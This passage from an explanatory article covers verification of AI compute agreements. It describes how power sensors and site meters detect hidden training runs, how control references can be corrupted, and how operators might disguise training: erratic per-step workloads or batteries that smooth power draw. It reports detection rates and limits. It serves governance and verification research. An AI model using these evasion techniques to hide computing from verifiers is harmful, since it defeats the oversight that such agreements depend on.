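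| 50 windows of training added to the 680 windows of declared work that the software learned from | Ordinary training | Yes with ordinary training, but not with a lighter form, of which the monitor still flagged 100% |

The failure in the first row can happen without anyone cheating. An inspector could put recordings in the wrong set by mistake, and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

The case in the second row is the hardest to detect because ordinary training looks so different from the declared work that it scores well above even a raised threshold, while hidden training mixed with inference falls below it. Kimpson concludes that a control must resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work the verifier is worried about. A verifier would need several controls, including different kinds of disguised training, and would have to run them on the operator's GPU with the same sensor.

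Keeping the reference clean from the start is safer. An inspector would have to be sure that the operator was not training a model while the verifier recorded the reference, which is hard to establish from the sensor alone. Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a similar problem when they compare weapons with a template, because somebody first has to show that the template is a genuine warhead.

### One meter for a whole site

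An agreement may not allow a sensor on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses simulated power readings to test whether a single meter on a site's supply could detect one large training run from the cycle in its power draw, which repeats about once a second.

The cycle's rate drifts in a real training run, because one slow or overheated chip holds up all the others. A test that looked for a fixed rate caught 98% of the training runs when the rate was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. A method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves follows a signal as its frequency changes. With a false alarm in 1% of honest recordings, it caught at least 96% of the runs from five minutes of data.

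The meter had to be fast enough to follow the cycle and had to average each reading over no more than half a second. When the researchers averaged over a full second, the busy and quiet parts of the cycle mostly canceled out, and detection fell to about a third.

They then tested eight ways of hiding the cycle. For 43 of the 46 settings they tried, the method caught at least 95% of the runs. The only effective disguise made extreme changes in the amount of work from one training step to the next. It kept the chips busy, but the model learned less from the same amount of computing. The strongest version hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings. In a small experiment, training a model equally well with that version took 93% more computing.

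A verifier can catch more hidden runs by watching for longer. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so an honest site should trigger about three false alarms. A run that the method detects in only 8% of recordings would trigger about 23, which is hard to explain by chance. Over a simulated day, the researchers caught 87% of the runs that used the strongest disguise, while falsely accusing about one honest site in a thousand. Some of the runs they missed triggered hardly more alarms than an honest site.

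A large battery or similar energy store could also hide the cycle by supplying power while the chips compute and recharging while they exchange data. This would not slow the training, though the operator would have to buy and maintain the equipment. A data center might have an innocent reason to install one, since grid operators want steadier loads. The paper suggests putting a second meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself.

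Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about measurements outside the building, where a 10 MW data center looks like other large, steady loads. That is fair for the average figures an electricity company normally keeps. The simulations suggest that a faster meter would pick up a signature, but nobody has confirmed this at a real site. The researchers had no facility data and did not check their model of inference against measurements. On the single A100 they tested, the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4%, but they expect a much larger swing when many chips work in step.

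Some permitted work could also trigger the alarm. Processing a large batch of stored requests may have a regular cycle like that of training, and so may software unrelated to AI.

### Why a weak limit and good detection can both be right

Kimpson and colleagues estimate the most computing an operator could hide if it could do anything the hardware allows. The classification studies test a limited set of disguises and report how often a detector caught them. A new disguise could lower those detection rates, but the upper bound of 1.16 would still hold as long as the energy measurements are valid for the GPU in question.

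The studies also define hidden computing differently. An operator that secretly multiplies zeros uses up part of the energy limit but gains nothing. A training detector would flag neither that work nor a secret chatbot service. The table compares how the methods handle different kinds of covert compute, assuming the operator has not corrupted the reference.

| What the operator hides | Total energy | Training detector | Signature check |
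|---|---|---|---|
| Training mixed with declared inference | Limits the amount | Usually detects it | Detected it in Kimpson's tests |
| A different kind of work, such as a scientific simulation | Limits the amount | Ignores it | Detects it |
| More of the same inference that the operator declared | Limits the amount | Ignores it | Probably misses it, because it matches the reference |

The choice of method therefore depends on what an agreement forbids. If it bans training at a site that may run inference, a verifier can rely mainly on the pattern of power use, and an operator would have to disguise the training for as long as it ran. If the agreement limits the total amount of computing, an operator could exceed the limit with ordinary inference, which neither kind of detector would flag, so the verifier would have to rely on total energy. To get a tight upper bound on computing from the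 energy, it would need to rerun some of the declared work and find out the operator's clock speed.
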